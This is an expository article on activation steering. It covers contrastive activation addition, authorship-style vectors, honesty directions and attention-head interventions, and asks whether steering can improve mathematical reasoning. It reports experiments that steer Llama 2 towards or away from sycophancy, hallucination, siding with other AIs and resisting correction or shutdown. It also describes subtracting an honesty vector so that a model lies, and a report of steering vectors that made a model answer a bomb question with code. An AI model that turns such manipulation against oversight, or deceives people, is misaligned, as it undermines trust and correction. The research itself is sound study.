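# Can activation steering carry reasoning ability as well as style, tone and honesty?

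## Steering vectors, and what it would mean for one to carry reasoning

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it runs. It leaves the prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, unchanged. Since 2023, researchers have used it to shift tone, writing style, honesty and personality traits in models including Meta's Llama 2. Whether it can also improve multi-step mathematical reasoning is less settled, and the answer depends a good deal on what "improve" means.

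A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. The running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, an activation has 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

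Steering inserts one addition into this process:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient that sets how strongly to steer. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The remaining layers use h′ instead of h.

The most common way to compute v is to take the mean activation over texts that have some property and subtract the mean over texts that lack it, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two formal texts give (3,1) and (5,1), and two casual ones give (1,1) and (1,3). The means are (4,1) and (1,2), so v = (3,−1). If the model's activation partway through a new sentence is (2,2), steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5,1.5). Steering with α = −0.5 would instead move it to (0.5,2.5),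 towards the casual side.

A vector that comes from such a subtraction is an extracted vector. We can also get a trained vector by freezing the model's weights and using gradient descent to adjust the numbers in v little by little until the model scores better on some loss or reward. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes this method as optimization-based. Subtraction can only find a contrast that the chosen examples already produce in the model's activations. A trained vector comes closer to the most that a fixed addition can do, because training can search for any direction that improves the score.

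### Why reasoning may differ from tone

A formal letter can keep the same tone from its first line to its last, so adding the same steering vector at every token is roughly suitable. In a solution to a maths problem, however, each step depends on the problem and on the steps before it. If one line gives 17 − 5 = 12, the next may need 12 × 3, and a vector computed earlier from other problems contains neither number.

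Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, point out that the same steering vector can have different effects, depending on the activation it is added to and how later layers process the sum. A vector might therefore work like a standing instruction, such as "write out the next step" or "check that", while the model's weights do the arithmetic.

Bigelow and colleagues have a theory that fits this reading. They treat steering as a shift in the model's belief about which concept is in play, say a persona c as against its absence c′. Given a text x, the log odds of c split into two terms:

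log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

Examples in the prompt add to the second term, while steering shifts the first by an amount that does not depend on the text. Fitted to yes-or-no persona questions, the model predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas. Because probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, a modest shift near the midpoint can flip the behaviour. This evidence comes from persona questions, not arithmetic, but by analogy a constant shift might tip a language model from answering immediately to working through the steps. It is much harder to see how a constant shift could supply the content of those steps.

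In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a case where editing an activation supplies the content a model reasons from. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they altered the activation at one written state to flip a hidden bit, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered state on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. But the edit depended on the state it replaced, and a steering vector is fixed in advance.

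The same researchers then tested ordinary averaged vectors on two word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors worked at 77 and 26 times the size of the activation change that occurs when the model does the task unaided. Scaled down to that size, they had under 2% of the effect that Shih and colleagues got by copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer. Evidently, a vector can push a model to the right answer without putting it in the state that normally leads to that answer. The evidence covers only one task and one layer per model, and neither task is mathematical, so it is more a reason for caution than a finding about reasoning.

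### Elicitation, transfer and new ability

The claim that a vector carries reasoning could mean three things. One is elicitation, where the vector makes a model use a skill it already has but often fails to use. Another is transfer, where a vector obtained from one model gives another model a skill. The boldest is that steering creates an ability the model did not have at all. All three predict a higher test score, so the score alone can't separate them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, where a latent ability and an absent one can look exactly alike before training.

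Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making more reliable what a model can already produce within a practical budget of samples and search, and creation as enlarging the set of things it can produce within that budget. Repeated sampling helps to tell the two apart. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so its answers to the same problem can differ. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

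Most of the evidence of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 grade-school problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's default answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved 23.5% of them at one sample each and all 29 within 64 samples, which is the pattern expected if training elicits an ability the model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell, meaning that the model became more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

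Training that adds new ability should let a model solve problems it previously failed even with many tries. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of a family of programming puzzles with 128 tries at each, then solved them all after staged training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds such gains only where pre-training had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, on grade-school maths, reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while the same training after supervised fine-tuning mostly sharpened existing ability. These methods all change the model's weights. A claim that a single steering vector adds new ability should need at least as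 much proof, because the vector only adds the same few thousand numbers at every token.

To test whether a steering vector transfers reasoning from one model (the donor) to another (the recipient), the donor's vector should be compared with one computed from the recipient's own activations. If both work equally well, the donor contributed nothing. If the recipient already solves the problems within 64 unsteered attempts, the donor's vector has elicited a skill the recipient already had. Persuasive evidence of transfer would be that the donor's vector lets the recipient solve problems that the donor solves but the recipient almost never solves without it.

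*Primitives and Paths* (2026) rightly treats pass@k as a proxy for what a base model can do. Pass@k can overstate that ability because more tries give the model more chances to guess correctly. If a blind guess is right 10% of the time on every problem and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 tries is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. Someone therefore has to check that the successful samples contain sound reasoning.

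### How far elicitation alone can raise a score

A small model shows how large a gain is possible with no improvement in skill. Let q be the chance that a language model writes out the steps, p the chance that any one step is right, n the number of steps a problem needs, and d the accuracy of a direct guess. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, accuracy is

A = q·pⁿ + (1 − q)·d

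If p = 0.95, n = 8 and d = 0.1, the model gets all eight steps right with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. If it writes out its steps 30% of the time (q = 0.3), its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 27%. Raising q to 0.9 more than doubles accuracy, to about 61%, without making the model better at any individual step. Making every step perfect while leaving q at 0.3 would raise accuracy only to 37%.

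These numbers are invented for illustration, and the formula ignores that real solvers sometimes catch their own mistakes. It still suggests two signs that a vector acts only on q. Accuracy cannot rise above pⁿ, here 66%, and the benefit shrinks as problems get longer. At 20 steps the same change in q lifts accuracy from 18% to 33%, and at around 45 steps it does nothing, because a chain of that many 95% steps is no better than a guess. A vector that improved the steps themselves could exceed the pⁿ limit because it would raise p.

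### Benchmarks and controls

Papers in this literature often use two test sets, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH consists of competition problems from seven subjects, graded by difficulty, and many papers use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. A program can check the answers in both. Pre-training covers this sort of material heavily, so a gain on either set is more likely to be elicitation than anything else.

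Gains from steering on these sets are often small. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several extraction methods on three open models of 8 to 9 billion weights. On 280 MATH-500 problems, the best method for each model beat the unsteered model by between 0.71 and 3.22 percentage points, or two to nine problems. With effects this small, a convincing study needs the following controls.

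- A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) gives a clean instance: a model that reads both images and text averaged 66.6% unsteered, 66.4% with random vectors and 68.3% with the reasoning vectors. Random noise is not always inert. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) it noticeably changed how often a model wrote "Wait", the usual sign of backtracking. One random draw may also be a fluke, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five. Better still is to add vectors made for unrelated tasks. Shih and colleagues found that in Qwen such vectors did as well as the proper one or slightly better, though a random vector did much worse.

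- A prompt that asks for steps. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, recovered about three quarters of the gain from one vector trained by reward just by putting the word "To" at the end of the prompt. Cai and colleagues found prompting slightly ahead of the best steering method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (52.1% against 51.8%, with 48.6% for the plain model). On Qwen3-8B their prompt lowered accuracy while steering raised it, so a study should try more than one wording before it declares that the vector has won.

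- Pass@k of the unsteered model, on the very problems that steering fixes. Without it there is no telling elicitation from new ability.

- The share of answers that finish. Models usually work under a cap on length, and a grader marks an unfinished answer wrong. Lu and colleagues built a vector by contrasting correct answers that fitted within a token budget with everything else, including answers that ran over. Given the openings of answers from that second group, the model completed 26.6% correctly without the vector and 66.0% with it, under the same cap on length. Some of that jump may be better reasoning and some may be stopping in time, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much is which.

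- A layer and coefficient chosen on separate data. A model with 30 layers and ten candidate coefficients offers 300 settings, and the luckiest of 300 will look good on any test. At 60% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error of the score is already about 2.2 points. Cai and colleagues extracted their vectors from 160 MATH-500 problems, tuned on another 60 and tested once on the remaining 280. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes its vectors from 100 MATH training problems and its coefficient from a held-out set before testing on MATH-500. The 66.0% that Lu and colleagues report comes from the same pool of problems on which they picked the layer and strength, so it probably flatters the vector somewhat; they rest their main claims on other tests.

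## Contrastive activation addition: behaviour, tone and writing style

### One pair of prompts

The simplest extracted vector needs only two short prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. Their method, activation addition, adds this vector to the activations of the opening tokens of the user's prompt at the same layer. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

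Adding a vector for the topic of weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

Turner and colleagues tested sentiment steering on two open models from Meta, OPT and Llama 3, using film reviews from IMDb. The model had to continue each review with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier checked whether it had. Disfluency in the table is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower is better.

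| Model and method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, prompted | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| OPT, activation addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, activation addition | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

The vector changed sentiment in both directions and in both models, but the text got noticeably worse each time. Turner and colleagues claim the best published result for turning negative reviews positive, based on Llama 3. On OPT, a rival decoding method called PREADD did better (62.4%), though its text was about three times as disfluent.

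They also checked that the wedding vector did not make the model forget facts. On 29,774 fill-in-the-fact sentences, the steered model ranked the right answer about as highly as the unsteered model did. But recalling a fact takes one step, and the researchers said they had not examined the effect on reasoning. They doubted that activation engineering could teach a model a new skill, but hoped it could bring out abilities the model already had. They pointed out that asking a model to think step by step raises its scores without giving it any new information, and suspected that vectors might bring out further abilities that no prompt can.

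### From one pair to hundreds

A single pair of prompts differs in many unintended ways. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually occur in. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of contrast pairs. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), became the standard way to extract steering vectors.

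Each pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two options. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researchers made two copies of the question, ended one with "A" and the other with "B", and ran both through the model. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, because that is the only token at which the copies differ. For a set D of such pairs, the vector at layer L is

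v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where a is the activation at layer L on the answer letter, and "matching" means that the answer shows the behaviour. Any single difference also contains the difference between the letters A and B. If the matching answer is A about as often as it is B, that part cancels in the average.

A single answer letter can carry a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because the activation at that letter evidently contains information about the text to come. When Panickssery and colleagues had Llama 2 continue writing after a given letter, the text usually justified that answer, even where the model would normally have given a different one.

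To choose a layer, the researchers tried every one with coefficients of 1 and −1 and kept the region with the largest effect. This was around layer 13 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-weight version. They chose the layer using the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used for the test, so the multiple-choice scores probably make the method look slightly better than it is. They then tried larger coefficients and found that the writing deteriorated, which limited how large the coefficient could be. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

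This procedure was applied to seven behaviours, with 290 to 1,000 pairs for each. The multiple-choice figures below are the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. For the open-ended figures, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 50 prompts, and GPT-4 rated how much of the behaviour the answers showed, from 0 to 10. Each cell lists the results for coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

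| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Instruction alone | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.79 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.52 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring rewards now | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.52 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
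| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.95 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Most rows show the expected effect, but there are exceptions, although the paper presents the method as working for all seven behaviours. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. The refusal vector changed the multiple-choice answers but not the free-text ones, and subtracting the vector for siding with other AIs increased that behaviour in free text. A vector can evidently change which of two lettered answers the model picks while having little effect on what it writes in free text.

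The best evidence for the method also comes from sycophancy. Adding the vector raised the model's sycophancy score on free text from 0.58 to 1.26, whereas fine-tuning on the same sycophantic answers lowered it to zero. Vectors that Panickssery and colleagues extracted from the Llama 2 base model also shifted the chat version's behaviour, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. This is about the easiest transfer possible, because the chat model is a fine-tuned copy of the base model.

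Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to test whether steering damaged general knowledge. They took ten questions from each subject and cut the options to two. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The researchers call the effect minimal, but a model that knows nothing would score 0.5 with two options, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of that margin. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues more broadly that steering often degrades performance markedly, and that many papers don't check for this or measure it in ways that understate the harm.

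Both Llama 2 models date from 2023 and are weak by present standards, so these scores are history. The recipe itself has lasted.

### Writing style

An author's style is harder to define than sycophancy or refusal, because it mixes word choice, sentence rhythm, viewpoint and the order of ideas. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) tested whether steering could use a short sample of a writer's work to make a model rewrite a text in that writer's style without changing its meaning.

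They split style into seven dimensions: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each dimension, a language model paraphrased the writer's sample four times, reversing only that dimension. For example, it made figurative prose literal. They averaged the activations over all tokens, then subtracted those of the paraphrases from those of the original style to get one vector per dimension. The main experiments combined the vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure.

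Combining the four vectors by plain averaging worked poorly. On the development set, the average scored 0.442 on StyleCAV, a similarity score from a model trained to compare style apart from topic. The figurative-language vector alone scored higher, at 0.463.

This may be because averaging the vectors keeps the component they share and lets the rest cancel out. Across 15 writers, the vectors for different dimensions all pointed in broadly similar directions because they had a large component in common, which Tran and colleagues call the authorship backbone. After they removed it, what remained of the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions in 60% of pairs, and this remainder made up 63% of a vector's length on average.

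Averaging the vectors (4,3) and (4,−1) gives (4,1), which loses most of the 3 because the second numbers have opposite signs. Tran and colleagues instead used a merging rule called PCB, which weights each number by its share of the total magnitude in that position. In this example, the second number becomes ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2, and the first stays at 4. The full rule also gives more weight to vectors that agree with the others. With the full rule, the four-dimension vector scored 0.485.

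To test whether the leftovers were just noise that happened to help, the researchers held the backbone fixed and varied how much of the merged leftovers they added to it. The backbone alone scored 0.267. Adding the leftovers in full raised the score to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. On their own, the leftovers pushed the text away from the target style.

Tran and colleagues then compared their full method with other approaches on Reddit posts, tweets and longer pieces, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. With Qwen, the full method scored 0.11 to 0.34 higher on StyleCAV than a prompt that described the same dimensions in words, but only 0.014 to 0.023 higher than a single style vector. With Llama, it scored higher than the single vector by 0.12 on Reddit posts, 0.20 on tweets and about 0.02 on longer pieces. The full method also searched for the best steering strength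 for each text, whereas the single-vector methods used a fixed strength, so some of the gain may come from that search rather than from splitting style into dimensions.

Human readers compared the Qwen version with TinyStyler, a model trained specifically for style transfer, on the Reddit posts that TinyStyler's training had partly covered. Excluding ties, they preferred the steered text in 114 of 185 judgments, or 61.6%. They did not compare the steered text with the prompted versions.

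In the same study, GPT-4.1 checked whether each paraphrase had changed the intended dimension more than any other. It had in 98.5% of cases for vocabulary and 93.5% for tone, but only 25.5% for structure. Structure is hard to change on its own because reorganising an argument also changes its sentences and wording. A contrast pair that differs only in the quality of its reasoning is likely to be just as hard to write.

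### Where the method fails

A CAA vector that shifts a behaviour on average can still fail on many individual questions, either by doing nothing or by pushing the wrong way. Its effect may also fade when the prompt differs from the ones used to build it. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found some behaviours practically unsteerable. Braun (2025) built on those results in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, testing CAA vectors on 36 two-option datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, still described the instability of steering as a puzzle.

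Braun found two warning signs that are visible before anyone steers anything. One is disagreement among the contrast pairs. Each pair gives a difference d, and the steering vector v is the mean of these differences. The cosine between d and v is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and a higher average cosine predicted more reliable steering. If all the differences have the same length, there is a neat identity:

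average cosine = length of v / length of each d

Suppose two pairs give the differences (3,1) and (3,−1). Their mean is (3,0), and the average cosine between each difference and the mean is 0.95. If the differences are (1,3) and (1,−3), the mean is (1,0) and the average cosine drops to 0.32. This second mean describes neither pair well because the two differences mostly cancel. Braun's other warning sign was overlap between the positive and negative examples when he projected them onto the steering direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reported both patterns a little earlier.

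Writing better prompts is unlikely to fix a bad steering vector. Braun extracted vectors with seven types of prompt, and they pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that the failures come from how the model represents the behaviour. He concludes that adding a fixed vector is often too simple an approximation, because one direction cannot capture a behaviour that takes different forms in different contexts.

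*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a more mundane cause of part of the variation. For a given coefficient, CAA adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. If the model's activation has 3 units of refusal on one request and −1 on another, adding 2 brings it to 5 and 1, so the final level still depends on the request.

Scattered differences are the main worry for mathematics. Polite sentences may have much the same features in common whatever their subject. But a wrong solution could differ from a right one by a sign error in one problem and a misread question in the next, and averaging those differences might leave very little signal.

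### Vectors against prompts

If a plain instruction works as well, there is little practical reason to edit activations. The comparison by Turner and colleagues is a weak test of this because OPT is a base model that was not trained to follow instructions. Prompting it for positive sentiment lowered its success rate.

The Llama 2 results are more informative but mixed. The vector alone scored higher than a short system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, on four of the seven behaviours. The prompt scored higher on sycophancy, refusal and preferring immediate rewards. Using both gave the highest score on five behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a limited number of prompts and that better ones might have a stronger effect.

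Instructions seem to work well for behaviours the model can choose directly, and a vector may be more useful for those it can't. Telling Llama 2 to care only about immediate rewards was more effective than the vector, with a score of 0.81 against 0.66. Telling it that it hallucinates a lot left its hallucination score roughly unchanged (0.54 before, 0.52 after), while the vector raised it to 0.78. Authorship style is especially hard to request, since few people could describe their own sentence rhythm precisely enough. When Tran and colleagues asked for an imitation of the sample, the models scored well on style largely by copying the sample's wording.

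Prompts work best for behaviour that is easy to describe, such as working through a problem step by step. A reasoning vector that only produces this behaviour is therefore unlikely to have much advantage over a prompt, which is consistent with the narrow margins between steering and prompting on MATH-500.

### Steering as a shift in belief

The belief account that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona questions offers a way to make sense of these uneven effects. In it, a vector adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a concept, whatever the text. If L is the log odds before steering, α the coefficient and k the shift for each unit of α, the probability of the behaviour is

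p = 1 / (1 + e^−(L + kα))

If kα = 2, the probability rises from 2% to 12% for a text that starts at L = −4, from 50% to 88% for one that starts at L = 0, and from 98% to just under 100% for one that starts at L = 4. The vector has the same effect on belief each time, but someone who looks only at the output would call it unreliable.

The Llama 2 figures allow a rough check of the belief account, because Panickssery and colleagues also steered the model under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour. On that account, the prompts should change L but not the vector's contribution. After converting the average probabilities to log odds, the shift for accepting shutdown is nearly the same in all three conditions: 1.15 with no system prompt, 1.19 with the encouraging one and 1.21 with the discouraging one. For siding with other AIs, the shifts are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.98, in the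 same order.

Other behaviours fit the account badly. For accepting correction, the shifts are 1.30, 1.26 and only 0.24, and the refusal vector's shift has the opposite sign under the encouraging prompt. Log odds computed from averaged probabilities are approximate, so small discrepancies mean little, but a change of sign is hard to attribute to the approximation. The account also can't explain why a vector shifts some individual questions in the wrong direction, since kα is supposed to be the same for every text. It seems to describe some vectors well under some conditions, and is a reasonable first guess for the rest.

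### One vector, four tasks

Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a direction in activation space stands for a concept. The hypothesis predicts that a larger steering coefficient will produce more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors will produce both concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both predictions.

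He used gradient descent to train a single vector v together with four coefficients, rewarding the desired responses and penalising departures from the model's normal output. At each coefficient, adding v steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and towards none of the other three. In another experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, and their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

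A little calculus shows how this can happen. Let F be everything the later layers do to an activation h. For a small coefficient,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at h. In this range, doubling α doubles the change in F, and the effects of two vectors add up. Once α is large enough, the approximation breaks down and the later layers can respond in a completely different way. Gradient descent can search for a direction along which those responses happen to be four useful ones.

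One objection is that such vectors are artificial, since Hewitt searched for a direction with this strange property and the average of several hundred natural contrasts may never have it. He replies that averages of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd too, that trained vectors generally steer better and damage the text less, and that anyone who wants to exclude his examples should define what makes a vector natural. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. His reply is fair, but proving that such vectors exist does not establish how often ordinary CAA vectors change their meaning with the coefficient. The orderly shifts for accepting shutdown suggest that some of them keep their meaning over a modest range.

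Another problem is that many different vectors can have the same effect. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular directions in a small Qwen model that each made it respond with code, even to a question about building a bomb. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of different vectors unavoidably produce indistinguishable behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from behaviour which direction the model itself uses.

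In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether a steering vector represents the concept it is named after. He used four methods to build vectors for 950 concepts from two benchmarks, AxBench and CryptoBench, in a small Gemma model. He then broke the vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which match recognisable concepts. The direction for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The dictionary may partly explain this, since it may not divide up concepts the way people do. Even so, we evidently can't infer much about a vector's contents from its name, which describes how someone made it or what it did to the output.

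Calling a vector that raises a maths score the model's "reasoning direction" assumes that doubling its coefficient would produce more reasoning and that a negative coefficient would produce less. Both assumptions need testing, especially for a vector trained by gradient descent, because Hewitt found his counterexamples with vectors trained this way.

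## Honesty and personality traits as directions in a model

An honesty vector has to change more than how a text sounds. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes honesty, which means asserting what the model believes, from truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. A model that believes a myth and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If it tried to lie about the same myth, it might state the truth by accident.

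A fixed vector could plausibly make a model more honest, but it cannot store the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. If adding the vector makes the model more truthful across those questions, the model's weights must already hold most of the answers. Honesty is therefore a better comparison for mathematics than tone is.

### An honesty direction from paired instructions

Zou and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering" for reading and changing high-level properties of a model through directions in its activations. To find the direction for honesty, they took a dataset of true statements and placed each one in two prompts, which had the same reply text and differed only in whether they told the model to be honest or dishonest. They cut the reply off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and recorded the activation at the last token each time.

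The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of points spreads out the most. PCA normally subtracts the mean of the points first, which would remove what the pairs have in common. To avoid this, the researchers flip the sign of every other difference. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4,1) and (4,−1). Their mean is (4,0), and subtracting it leaves (0,1) and (0,−1), so PCA would return the second axis, on which the pairs disagree. With the first difference flipped, the points are (−4,−1) and (4,−1). Subtracting their mean leaves (−4,0) and (4,0), so PCA returns the first axis, which the pairs share. An axis has no sign, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine which end is the honest one.

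The resulting direction separated held-out honest and dishonest prompts more than 90% of the time. This shows that it distinguishes two instructions, but not quite that it distinguishes lies from sincere statements. The steering results are stronger evidence because steering changed whether the model answered truthfully. Without steering, the model named Everest as the world's highest mountain. Subtracting the honesty vector made it claim that the highest mountain was in the United States. When a prompt told the model to lie, adding the vector made it name Everest again.

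The researchers also built a lie detector that takes the dot product of each token's activation with the honesty direction, negates it, and sums the results over 20 middle layers. It gave high scores to deliberate lies and hallucinations, but also to phrases such as "say that I did better", where the model was only discussing the consequences of lying. A similar immorality detector reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both directions seem to track the topic of lying or immorality as well as the intention to lie or act immorally.

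### What the TruthfulQA scores measure

The main test in this early work was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model scores a point if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any false one. The table shows the percentages Zou and colleagues obtained with two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Ranges cover the results from three sets of examples used to find the truth direction.

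| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Model rates each answer's truth in words | 32.2 | 50.3 |
| Reading a truth direction in the activations | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 |
| Steering with a fixed vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Steering with a vector recomputed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Training small additions to the weights | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The third row shows results without steering. The researchers pick the answer whose activation lies furthest along the truth direction. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this method scored between 65.9% and 69.8%, compared with 29.9% for standard scoring. They conclude that the model knowingly gives answers that differ from its own idea of the truth, and that larger models may be less honest.

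"Knowingly" is a strong word for this, because a model trained to predict text will give high probability to what people often write, and people often write myths. The knowledge also wasn't especially well hidden. The 70-billion-weight model scored 59.2% when asked to rate the truth of each answer in words, so a prompt alone closed most of the gap.

In the steering rows, the gain depends heavily on the type of vector. Zou and colleagues' best-known result, a gain of 18.1 percentage points, came from what they call a contrast vector. They run each input through the model under two instructions, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and add the difference between the activations. They recompute the vector for every input, which takes more than three times the usual computation. A single fixed vector gained 3.1 points on the smaller model and 6.5 on the larger. Telling the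 model to be more truthful did not help on this test, so the contrast vector has some effect that the instruction lacks. But most of the gain came from tailoring the vector to each question, and a steering vector in the usual sense is the same for every question.

### Shifting chosen attention heads

A few months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) had steered LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, towards truthful answers by acting on its attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and each adds its own contribution to the residual stream.

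The researchers ran TruthfulQA questions through the model with true and false answers attached, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each head at the last token. Many heads did no better than chance. The best one told true answers from false on 83.3% of held-out examples. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted each one's output at every step of generation:

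x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the output of the head, θ is the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α is the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves by 3 units along θ. Since θ, σ and α don't depend on the question, the shifts in a layer add up to one constant vector. Inference-time intervention is therefore ordinary steering, restricted to vectors that the chosen heads can write into the residual stream.

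Steering with heads and directions found from 5% of the questions raised the share of true answers in free text from 31.6% to 49.1%. A model can score well on that measure by declining to answer, so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Steering raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it more, to 49.5%, and combining the examples with steering gave 51.4%. The gains from steering were larger on two versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, with the main score rising from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna.

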